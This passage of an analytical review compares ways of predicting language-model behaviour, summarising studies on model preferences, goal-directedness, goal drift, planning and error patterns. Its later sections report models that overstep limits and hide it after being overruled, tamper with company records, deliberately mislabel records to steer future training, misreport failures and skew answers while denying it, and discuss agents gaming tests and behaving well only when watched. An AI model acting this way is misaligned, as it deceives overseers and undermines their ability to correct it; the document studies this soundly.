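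As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. But several models had a strong tendency to choose the first option, or the second. Excluding those models somewhat weakened the link between capability and coherence for the questions, and made it indistinguishable from zero for the professional tasks. Wang and colleagues reply that a model with such a tendency is incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair, but the cause matters for prediction, because choices that result from this tendency are easy to predict from the order of the options but can't be predicted from their utilities.

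It is also unclear what a model gives up by choosing a task. A person who agrees to sort 160 words gives up part of an afternoon. Wang and colleagues use the number of tokens to measure effort, but acknowledge that it may be a poor measure. Their experiments show that models choose consistently between tasks they will actually have to do, but did not test whether models do their preferred tasks any better.

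Even preferences estimated from a model's choices can fail to predict its choices in a different setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much models cared about their own payoff, a partner's payoff, equality and the environment, then used the estimates to predict their moves in games. The comparison covered only the final round of each game, when the models had no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were still inaccurate, most consistently about how much money the models would take for themselves.

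### Diagnoses, advice and refusals

Smolin and Wilder studied only beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimated preferences as well. They gave four models medical cases and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain disease. Separately, they asked the models to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They then worked out which preferences would best explain the decisions.

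For example, suppose that missing the disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring is half as bad as a false alarm. To minimise expected cost, a model should rule out the disease when its probability is below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50%, and defer in between. An observer who sees a model switch at those two probabilities can infer the relative costs.

The fitted costs matched 61–82% of each model's decisions. When Yamin and colleagues asked the models to state their own costs, the stated costs matched only 24–60%. So a model's choices predict its other choices better than its stated priorities do. But the higher figures are weaker evidence than they look, because some models deferred almost every case, a pattern that many different costs would explain, and Yamin and colleagues appear to have checked the fitted costs on the same decisions they used to fit them.

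The researchers also tried to change the models' behaviour, which is a harder test. When they told a model which costs to use, the fitted preferences predicted moderately well how much its decisions would improve (a correlation of 0.56). When they told it the true probability of disease, the prediction failed, with a slightly negative correlation. If a model is described as an agent, better information should change its beliefs but not its preferences. But seeing a probability also made the models much less willing to defer, as if their preferences had changed.

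Measured preferences have predicted models' advice better than they have predicted other behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute had five leading models rank 72 possible recipients of donations. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give money to. Ranking the recipients by how often a model recommended them gave almost the same order as the model's preferences, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When asked how to divide $100,000, the models also gave more to the recipients they preferred.

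The models often refused to recommend a donation, and they refused more often when the recipients were less preferred (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). When three of the models refused in cases involving favoured recipients, they almost always gave the reason that donating was a personal decision, but they gave that reason in only 51–61% of refusals involving the least favoured recipients.

These correlations are high partly because the questions are similar. A model asked which recipient it prefers can give nearly the same answer when asked who should get the money. Refusals are a harder test, because nobody had asked the models which requests they would turn down.

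Slama and colleagues then had models answer questions for a user in a reading quiz, where correct answers would win money for one of the recipients. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. On longer tasks using software tools, preferences made no detectable difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one.

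### Offering models what they prefer

Trying harder may not help much on a quiz question, which has one right answer, but writing leaves more room for improvement. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when success would lead to an outcome they prefer.

They first fitted utilities for seven models, using the same method as Mazeika and colleagues. The outcomes involved saving people of various religions or nationalities, saving animals, or adopting political policies. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices well, with an average accuracy of 94.4% and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

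The models then entered imaginary competitions, writing essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each model was told in the prompt that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if its entry was judged the best. Each comparison used two entries by the same model on the same task, one written for an outcome in the top third of that model's ranking and the other for an outcome in the bottom third. There were 75 comparisons for each combination of model, task and type of outcome, or 8,400 in total.

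Three other language models judged each pair without seeing what the sponsor had offered. They called more than half of the pairs a tie. In the rest, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), compared with the 50% expected if preferences had no effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

The same tasks and judges did detect other influences.

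| What differed between the two prompts | Which entry the figure refers to | Share of wins, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor's outcome was one the model ranked high or low | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| The prompt did or did not urge the model to do its very best | Urged | 76.8% |
| The prompt called the model "world-class" or "skilled" | World-class | 61.2% |
| The sponsor would fund something harmful, or there was no sponsor | Harmful | 40.5% |

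Urging the model to do its best also changed the text measurably. For example, the incident reports became about 66 words longer, and their proposals for preventing a repeat became more concrete. Changing only the sponsor's outcome had no reliable effect of this kind. Zhou and Ackerman remark that the model wrote no better when 1,000 lives could be saved than when nothing was at stake.

### What the result leaves open

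Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the models were already writing as well as they could. They compared entries written for high-ranked outcomes with entries from the ordinary prompt, which exhortation had easily beaten. The entries for high-ranked outcomes won 48.6% of the time, so the models had room to improve but did not write better for the outcomes they ranked highly.

The difference in utility does not seem to have been too small either, since pairs with larger differences showed no reliable tendency towards better results. Letting the models reason before writing also did not help, although Zhou and Ackerman tried this only with essays.

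Disbelief is harder to rule out. A model might doubt that any sponsor would save a thousand terminally ill people because of a good essay. The harmful outcomes did affect the writing, which shows that the models weren't ignoring the sponsor, but not that they believed it. Developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, and mentioning such a project might be enough to make the writing worse. A follow-up could ask each model how likely the sponsor is to do what it promises, and check whether preferences affect the writing more when the model gives a higher probability.

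The prompt also included instructions to focus solely on the essay topic and not to mention the competition, which may have led the models to disregard what was at stake. A model may also not have inferred that extra effort would noticeably improve its chance of winning, whereas an exhortation is a direct instruction to make that effort.

Some evidence from other tasks suggests that preferences can affect how hard a model tries. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to send money to various recipients with a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times they tried before giving up. All the models tried more times for some recipients than for others. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the most persistent when they could choose the recipient. The experiment was exploratory, with 50 runs for each model and recipient, but it is the clearest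 sign so far that the negative result for writing may not apply to every kind of effort.

In one of the main experiments in *Value Leakage*, a user asks for the most accurate estimate possible of the number of spots on all the giraffes in the world. The user has a bet with a friend, and money will go to a good cause if the estimate is below 40 million and to a bad one if it is above. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million, then kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while stating that the bet was not affecting its answer. Most of the models that Betley and colleagues tested gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold would help the good cause.

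One possible reason a good cause changes an estimate but not an essay is that the model can secure the donation just by giving a different number. A better essay only improves the odds in a competition, and the model would have to work out how to write it. Retrying a payment is more like the estimate, since each attempt is another decision about whether this recipient should get the money. If this explanation is right, preferences affect behaviour mainly when an available answer or action directly brings about the preferred outcome. One test would be to tell a model that the sponsor will pay for every essay above a certain length.

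Betley and colleagues mostly inferred the models' values from the same behaviour that the values were meant to explain, so their results are weaker evidence for the agent frame than a preference measured beforehand would be. One experiment avoids this problem by having models rate leisure activities first and then, in a separate conversation, asking them to pick one of two activities at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's picks closely followed its ratings (a correlation of about 0.8), but the link disappeared when the model had a tool for flipping a coin.

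### What the other frames would have predicted

Fitted preferences have predicted choices, advice and refusals fairly well, but they have hardly predicted the quality of written work at all. One success is the coin-flip experiment described earlier, in which Claude favoured the result that led to a task it preferred. The persona and mechanistic accounts can be compared with this record only after the fact, because nobody wrote down predictions from them in advance.

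| Behaviour | Did measured preferences predict it? | Persona account | Mechanistic account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between tasks or outcomes | Mostly, but less well in new settings | The character picks what it would like | The model picks what its training made likely, and some models favour one position |
| Giving advice and refusing | Yes | The character shares its opinions and avoids causes it dislikes | The same learned associations affect all the answers |
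| Writing well | No | A professional does the same work for any client | Quality depends on the instructions, since training rewards following them |

The persona account fits the results of Zhou and Ackerman's experiment well. A conscientious translator does not translate worse because the client supports the wrong charity, but may work reluctantly for a client who plans to hurt people. The effect of the words "world-class" fits best, because they change who is supposed to be writing without offering anything in return. But if the models had tried harder to save a thousand lives, supporters of the account could have explained that just as easily, since a kind-hearted character might well do the same.

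The aversion to tedium is similarly ambiguous. Wang and colleagues think it conflicts with the character of a helpful assistant, who ought not to mind sorting words. But most people in the training text would mind, and the Assistant may have learned the aversion from them. Comparing the models with their base models would have helped to show where the preference came from, but Wang and colleagues could not do this.

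Slama and colleagues suggest that the preferences may be associations learned from text, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but too weak to affect the models' work. Training models to be helpful may also overwhelm any preference once a user has asked for something. If the preferences are learned associations, they should predict behaviour less well the more a task differs from the questions used to measure them. The results for donation advice, refusals and quiz scores fit that pattern, in that order. The giraffe estimates do not, since counting spots has nothing to do with choosing a charity.

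Training is also a good guide to which preferences a model will have. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have each of several levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of one model on documents describing AI users as either generous or exploitative. In a game where a player can send money to a stranger, who may return some, the copy trained on descriptions of exploitative users sent less.

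One result is hard to reconcile with describing the model as a goal-directed agent. When the other player was an AI user with a record of returning money, both copies forecast that sending the full $10 would bring back about $15. Yet the copy trained on exploitative users sent only $3.70, compared with about $8.60 for the other. Since their forecasts were nearly the same, the training must have changed something else. That could be called a preference, such as a dislike of AI users, but someone who knew only the model's forecasts would have predicted the wrong amount, while someone who knew its training data would at least have guessed that it would send less.

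These models could still be described as agents with some other goal. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work for the outcomes they rank highly, and found that the models wrote much better when the user simply asked them to. An agent whose goal was to do what the user asked would behave in much the same way, and would have no reason to care whom the sponsor was going to save.

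## Whether models pursue the goals they are given

If models mostly pursue the goals users give them, we should be able to predict their behavior from the request. A poor result counts against this only if the model had the skill to do better and didn't use it, since a bad chess player can want to win as much as a good one.

### Ability and effort

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". To measure this separately from capability, they split a task into parts and tested the model on each part alone. They used the results to calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it did every part as well as it could, and then gave it the whole task.

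In the simplest task, the model is given three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and asked to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block any number of times, but the readings are noisy. A reading of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, and averaging four readings halves the error. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded the error. A simulation then added similar errors to the true heights, stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and repeated this 10,000 times. The average height of these towers is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully as it does when measuring is its only task.

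The score compares this with the model's real towers and with towers built at random:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skills − random result).

Suppose random towers average 15 cm, a model would average 17 cm if it fully used its skills, and it actually averages 16.5 cm. The model scores 1.5/2, or 75%. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 100% if it fully uses the skills it has.

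| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Build those towers, although a fifth of the moves go wrong at random and irrelevant text sometimes appears | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
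| Combined | Do all of this, starting with blocks of unknown height | All of the above |

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, especially when measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead anyway, building towers that were not the best available. The length of the larger task was not the main cause, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

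Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. The forum post *GDM paper* puts both above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and objects that a test on which models already score this high cannot show whether later models are more goal-directed. The objection seems right. The shortfall was found in models from early 2025, and these tasks would probably reveal little about current ones.

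The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is the more useful result for prediction. The order was also similar when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. So a model's effort on one task gives some indication of its effort on another, at least when the tasks involve toy blocks.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" made it build better towers, but still not as good as its skills allowed. One possible reason is that developers also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and measuring a block ten times conflicts with both. Someone who treats the model as a goal-directed agent could therefore add "finish soon" to its goals. Adding that goal would do more than explain away the result if it led to a correct prediction, for instance that the model will measure more often when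 one short command returns ten readings.

### Keeping a goal under pressure

A model can also start with the right goal and later drift from it. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit. News and messages from stakeholders pressed them to buy shares in low-emission companies instead, and the simulation made the two aims incompatible. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted away from the profit goal. The newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept to it for all 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

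The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal. The instruction to maximise profit was still there, but Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash now drifted from it too. With reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably went back to pursuing profit.

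A model pursuing profit would have had good reason to sell the shares it inherited. The simulator frame explains this behavior better, because a record of an agent buying green shares plausibly continues with more purchases of green shares. But this explanation came after the result, and it doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 was unaffected.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote its original instructions to favour low emissions. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit, but Claude with reasoning usually switched. In the runs without reasoning, one could have predicted the models' behaviour from their earlier trades but not from their current instructions.

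How well a model obeys its instructions in general also did not predict drift. When a user directly contradicted the original instructions, Qwen3-235B stuck to them more often than any model except the two from the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the models most likely to drift when shown another agent's record. This matters for long projects, where one agent often takes over another's unfinished work.

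### A language model in a maze

In the study of GPT-OSS-20B discussed earlier, Arghal and colleagues examined both the model's moves and its internal activity. They tested it on grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, some completely open and others as dense as a maze. The model chose an optimal move about 97% of the time in the smallest grids and 79% in the largest.

The researchers mirrored the grids, rotated them, and swapped the start with the goal, which changed the layout but not the difficulty. None of these changes made a detectable difference to the model's performance. If the model had relied on a habit such as preferring to move right, some of them should have hurt it. When a locked door blocked the way, the model also made the necessary detour to fetch the key, and it reached the goal every time.

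In the experiment described earlier, the model wasted moves on a key that opened nothing. In another grid, the key lay on one of two equally short routes to the goal, and the model picked it up 67% of the time. That preference is compatible with pursuing only the goal, but the wasted moves in the other grid are not.

The probes that recovered the model's internal map correctly identified the contents of about 75% of squares just before the model began to reason. On average, they placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, even in the largest grids, but they were less accurate for walls.

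On average, 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the map recovered by the probe, which suggests that many of them came from bad information. Some of those moves must have fit the recovered map by luck, though, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. The true map also predicted the model's moves better overall than the recovered map did, so an observer who could see the grid would have gained little by using the recovered map instead.

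Another probe was used to predict the model's next moves. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. For longer sequences, the probe did better before the model reasoned. It then got five moves in a row right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing, and did so less often afterwards. The map also became harder to recover after reasoning, with accuracy falling to about 60%. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning shifts the network's activity from representing the surroundings and the longer route towards representing the next step. The model may also have less need to hold a whole route in its activity once it can refer back to its written reasoning.

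Being able to read a plan from a model's activity doesn't show that the model uses it. Copying in activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else changed the model's choice of move only when every layer was altered at once.

### Planning inside networks

Better evidence comes from experiments that change a suspected plan and check whether the behaviour changes with it. Erik Jenner and colleagues did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied Leela's network with the program's search turned off, so it had to choose a move in a single pass. They used puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not.

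Jenner and colleagues ran the chess network Leela on a slightly altered position, copied its activity for one square into a run on the original position, and measured how much less likely the right move became. The drop was unusually large when the copied activity came from the square where Leela's next move would land, after the opponent's reply. A simple probe of the network's activity could also predict that later move with 92% accuracy. The researchers had picked puzzles where looking ahead should help and that had one clear best line of play, so the result shows that the network can look ahead, but not how often it does.

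In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues found planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error over about 250 million steps, without being given a planning procedure. The researchers trained probes to read, for each square, whether the player or a box would later move there and from which direction. Together these readings formed a route. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network more time to compute.

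They then edited the network's activity to encode a different route. In levels with both a short and a long route, this could make the player take the long one, so the route encoded in the network helped cause the player's moves.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports something similar in a language model. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the end of that line, before the model began the next one. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they activated features for an unrelated word in other poems, the model wrote a line leading up to that word about 70% of the time.

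The agent frame doesn't require internal planning, as Orseau and colleagues' Go example showed, but planning is a reason to trust the frame's predictions in unfamiliar situations. A network that computes where its moves lead can do more than repeat what worked before. However, the plans in these experiments were short, covering a few moves in chess, one level of a puzzle or one line of verse, and the goal of ending on "rabbit" lasted only until the line was finished. Planning the rhyme also fits the simulator frame, since poets often choose a rhyme first and write towards it.

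### The right frame with the wrong goal

A system can also competently pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

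The designers specified the reward correctly, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin. But the coin was at the end of every training level, so the reward could not favour getting the coin over reaching the end. Once the coin moves, we can predict the agent correctly from the goal of reaching the end, but not from the designers' goal. Placing the coin randomly in just a few per cent of the training levels made the problem much less common.

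The CoinRun agent may not have had a goal at all. CoinRun levels run from left to right, so "keep going right and jump over things" predicts the same behaviour as "reach the end". Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is better evidence of a goal. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, then moved the cheese. The agent went to the corner anyway. Getting there often means going left or down for a while, so an agent with only a habit of moving up and right would soon have got stuck against a wall.

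In a third experiment, which resembles the case of the useless key, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so the agent benefited from collecting every one. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent collected more than it could use.

Someone who wants to predict such failures can list the goals that would have earned the same rewards in training, then look for situations where those goals lead to different behaviour. The agent frame helps with the second step. It depends most on the mechanistic frame for identifying which goal on the list the system has learned, which requires either knowledge of the training or a test in those situations.

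Written instructions narrow down the goals a language model might be pursuing, but not to a single goal. An agent trained on software tasks with reliable tests has been rewarded for both passing tests and writing working programs, because the same programs did both. Telling it to write a working program helps only if training has taught it to distinguish that from passing the tests.

### Longer work

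Soares expected systems that could manage long projects to look more and more as if they wanted things, and AI agents have since become much better at long projects. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, as EconoTimes (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*.

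A modest improvement in skill at each step of a task could double the success rate like this, without any change in how the agents pursue goals. Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any step fails. An agent that gets each step right 86.3% of the time completes about 23% of tasks, and one that gets each step right 92.5% of the time completes about 46%.

But the agents may also have become better at noticing a failed step and trying something else, which is what Soares meant by wanting. Completion rates aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but someone could do so by using records of the agents' work to count how many steps failed and how often the agents recovered.

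OpenAI's estimates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The agents presumably had clear instructions in both cases. Knowing the type of task therefore helps more in predicting whether an agent will succeed than knowing that it is trying to finish.

Hong (November 2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts. This looks like Gemini 1.5 Pro measuring each block only once, but on a much larger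 scale.

The cause might instead be a lack of skill. In an earlier round of these tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who wanted to know the truth would have checked the empty answers first, but GPT-6 Astra may not have been able to recognise that the limit had caused them.

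One could settle this with Everitt and colleagues' method, by showing the model the same results on their own and asking it why 22% of the answers are empty. If it usually identifies the output limit, it had the skill but did not use it during the project, and predicting its behavior from the goal of doing good research would be misleading. If it cannot, its mistake is compatible with that goal. Running the same test on Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would also show whether the 17-point gap reflects a difference in effort or in abilities that the benchmarks miss.

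As models complete longer tasks, the agent frame's prediction that they will finish what they were asked to do becomes more accurate. The tool frame predicts this too, so it is no reason to prefer either. The frames differ more over what a model will do when it can't complete a task by permitted means. Knowing a coding agent's goal becomes more important as its skill increases, because a stronger agent gets far enough to exploit a flaw in the tests, while a weak one gives up or breaks something long before discovering it.

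## Whether failures look like a wrong goal or like noise

Suppose a coding agent fails the same task ten times. If it deletes a difficult test every time, we can assume that it only wants the tests to pass and predict that it will delete the test on the eleventh run too. If it breaks something different each time, no assumed goal would help much, because the failures have nothing in common. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured which of these patterns language models' failures resemble more.

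### Bias and variance

Their method splits error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the target and the model's average result over many attempts. Variance is how much the attempts differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues then define

error incoherence = variance / error.

This is 0 when every attempt goes wrong in the same way, and 1 when the attempts scatter evenly around the right result.

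The results for programming tasks record which tests the model's code passed in each of 30 attempts. If the code passes a test in a share *q* of the attempts, the error on that test is 1 − *q*, the squared bias is (1 − *q*)² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*). For example, a model that always passes the first of three tests, never passes the second, and passes the third half of the time has squared biases of 0, 1 and 0.25 on the three tests, and variances of 0, 0 and 0.25.

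| Test | Share of attempts passed | Error | Bias² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

Its error incoherence is 0.25/1.5, or 17%. Another agent that passes each test half the time makes just as many errors, but its error incoherence is 0.75/1.5, or 50%.

The first agent is easier to predict, but its consistent error doesn't have to come from a goal. It might fail the second test every time because it never learned how leap years work. Claude Haiku 4.5's habit of denying correct sums would also count as bias.

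### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested models from summer 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software repairs, and questions about the models' attitudes, for example to being shut down.

On every task, errors were less consistent when the models had reasoned for longer or taken more actions. Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at one question about being disconnected. The researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable, but a model with a stable goal of staying running would presumably have given the same answer each time.

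Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were much less consistent. But when the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4, possibly because unusually long reasoning is a sign that a model is struggling, while a larger budget gives it a chance to catch its mistakes.

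Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the errors that remained were more consistent in larger models. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy.

Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance, as statistical theory predicts, but did not change bias. This method works for exam questions but not for most agent actions, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

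The researchers also reported an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 machines, organisms, humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well a single goal explained their behaviour. In every category, those ranked more intelligent tended to rank lower for having a single goal. One critic suggested that intelligent things may pursue more complicated goals. That could be true, but observers can't use a goal to predict behaviour if it is too complicated for them to recognise.

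### Dynamical systems before optimisers

Hägele and colleagues give a general reason to expect inconsistent failures. A dynamical system is anything whose present state determines its next state, or the probabilities of its next states. A language model is a dynamical system because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. An optimiser is a dynamical system that moves towards the same target from wherever it starts. Optimisers for a given target make up a vanishingly small share of all possible dynamical systems, so a language model will act like one only if training makes it do so.

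A critic replied that this argument proves too much, because systems that write grammatical English are also a tiny share of the possibilities, and training still produces them. One of the researchers answered that the example supports the argument, since developers have to work for every useful property. In their view, nobody should assume that a network will learn to pursue goals reliably before it learns the right goal.

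To see which comes first, the researchers trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers, to imitate a simple optimiser. The optimiser finds the lowest point of a long, narrow mathematical valley by taking short steps downhill. The networks read each position as a string of digits and learned to predict the optimiser's next step. Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

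Larger networks ended up closer to the bottom. As networks grew, their average final position improved much faster than the scatter around it shrank, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the target faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

This demonstration leaves out what makes wrong goals likely. The CoinRun agent described earlier could earn its reward by going for either the coin or the end of the level, whereas these networks had only one target to learn. A critic added that the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at something else. The networks always took the step to which they assigned the highest probability, so the scatter came from the different starting points, not chance.

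Hägele and colleagues also point out that variance builds up over a long task unless something corrects it. But consistent errors build up too, and faster. Suppose each step adds a random error of typical size 0.1 and a steady push of 0.01 in one direction. After 100 steps, the variance is 100 × 0.1² = 1, and the squared bias is (100 × 0.01)² = 1. After 400 steps, the variance is 4 and the squared bias is 16. So a longer task doesn't make noise a larger share of the error if there is even a slight steady push towards the wrong result. The measurements are therefore more informative than the theory behind them, because they suggest that these models had little such push on these tasks.

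### Objections to the measure

The measure covers only errors, but the researchers first called it just "incoherence", and many of the objections concerned that word. Readers took it to mean that more capable models behave less sensibly, which some found absurd when AI companies were competing to build agents that could stay on course for longer. For a single test, the formulas above make error incoherence equal to *q*, the pass rate, so an agent that passes 999 times in 1,000 scores 0.999 and a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0.

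Hägele and colleagues accepted much of this. They agreed that the broken model counts as coherent by their definition, and that their blog post had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The revised post uses the term "error incoherence" for a measure of what errors look like rather than how often they occur. One of the researchers also distinguished this measure from whether the errors *within* a single attempt fit together.

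That distinction matters a great deal for safety. Suppose an agent steals a company's data in one run out of ten, and every step of that run serves the theft. If the test measures only whether the agent steals, its error incoherence is 90%, and the theft looks like noise. One of the researchers, replying to a similar objection, argued that a wrong goal is less dangerous when it isn't consistent across copies of a model or over time. That is a fair point about projects that need many copies to cooperate for months, but one agent might complete a theft in an afternoon.

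A critic also worried about a model that behaves well whenever anyone is measuring it. The researchers replied that a deceptive model's failures would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But a test would show this bias only if the model let that outcome happen during the test.

Another reader doubted that comparing long and short attempts at the same question had controlled for difficulty. For some questions, a short argument may make only one answer look plausible, while someone who keeps arguing can find a case for several. Long attempts would then vary more whether a person or a model made them, and the trend would come from the questions rather than the models. Researchers could test this by checking whether people's answers to the same questions also vary more when they think for longer.

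Another critic thought the main result was obvious. On this view, harder tasks cause more mistakes, and there is no reason for wrong goals to become more common at the same rate, so mistakes must make up a growing share of failures. The researchers defended measuring it anyway, because they trust data trends more than thought experiments as a guide to future systems. They described the trend with length as extremely robust and the relationship with size as complex.

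The choice of tasks may be the result's biggest limitation. Hägele and colleagues believe that training had not meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing on these tasks. Where training has done so, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model will pursue the badly chosen target more reliably. Their study is therefore good evidence about ordinary mistakes on difficult questions, but weaker evidence about agents that developers have rewarded for passing flawed tests.

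### Staged tests in 2026

To find out whether models ever pursue something nobody asked for, researchers can put them in situations designed to elicit that behavior. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models from six companies simulated jobs as agents. They looked for serious failures, then ran each scenario 20 times per model to see how often the failures recurred.

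In one scenario, the agent works at an AI company and objects to an experiment on ethical grounds, but the project's leader overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. Among the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in a single run. Many of the eleven blocked or changed the experiment without permission but told the team.

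Another scenario produced much less consistent behaviour. A company founder asks the agent to help wind up the business, and the company's files suggest that he has taken money owed to investors. In some runs, GPT-5.5 helped him hide this. In others it refused to continue, and in others it warned the investors without telling him. It tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs. Neither "do what the user asks" nor "protect the investors" would have reliably predicted what it did in the next run.

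The simplest of these tests was also the most useful for comparing frames. Lynch and colleagues showed a model a record of another AI refusing, for ethical reasons, an instruction such as helping to maintain a mass surveillance system. The model had to label the record as compliant or non-compliant. The correct label was always "non-compliant", but the stated use of the labels varied.

Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when it was told in the prompt that records labelled non-compliant would help train future models *not* to behave this way. The rate fell to 3.3% when it was told that records labelled compliant would be used for this training instead. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rate fell from 85.6% to 16.7%.

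This closely resembles the test for agents that Kenton and colleagues proposed, which is to change what an action achieves and see whether the system changes its action. Neither random error nor a fixed habit of approving of refusals would vary with the consequences of the label like this. Treating the model as an agent predicts the change if we assume that the model's goal is for future models to keep refusing such requests.

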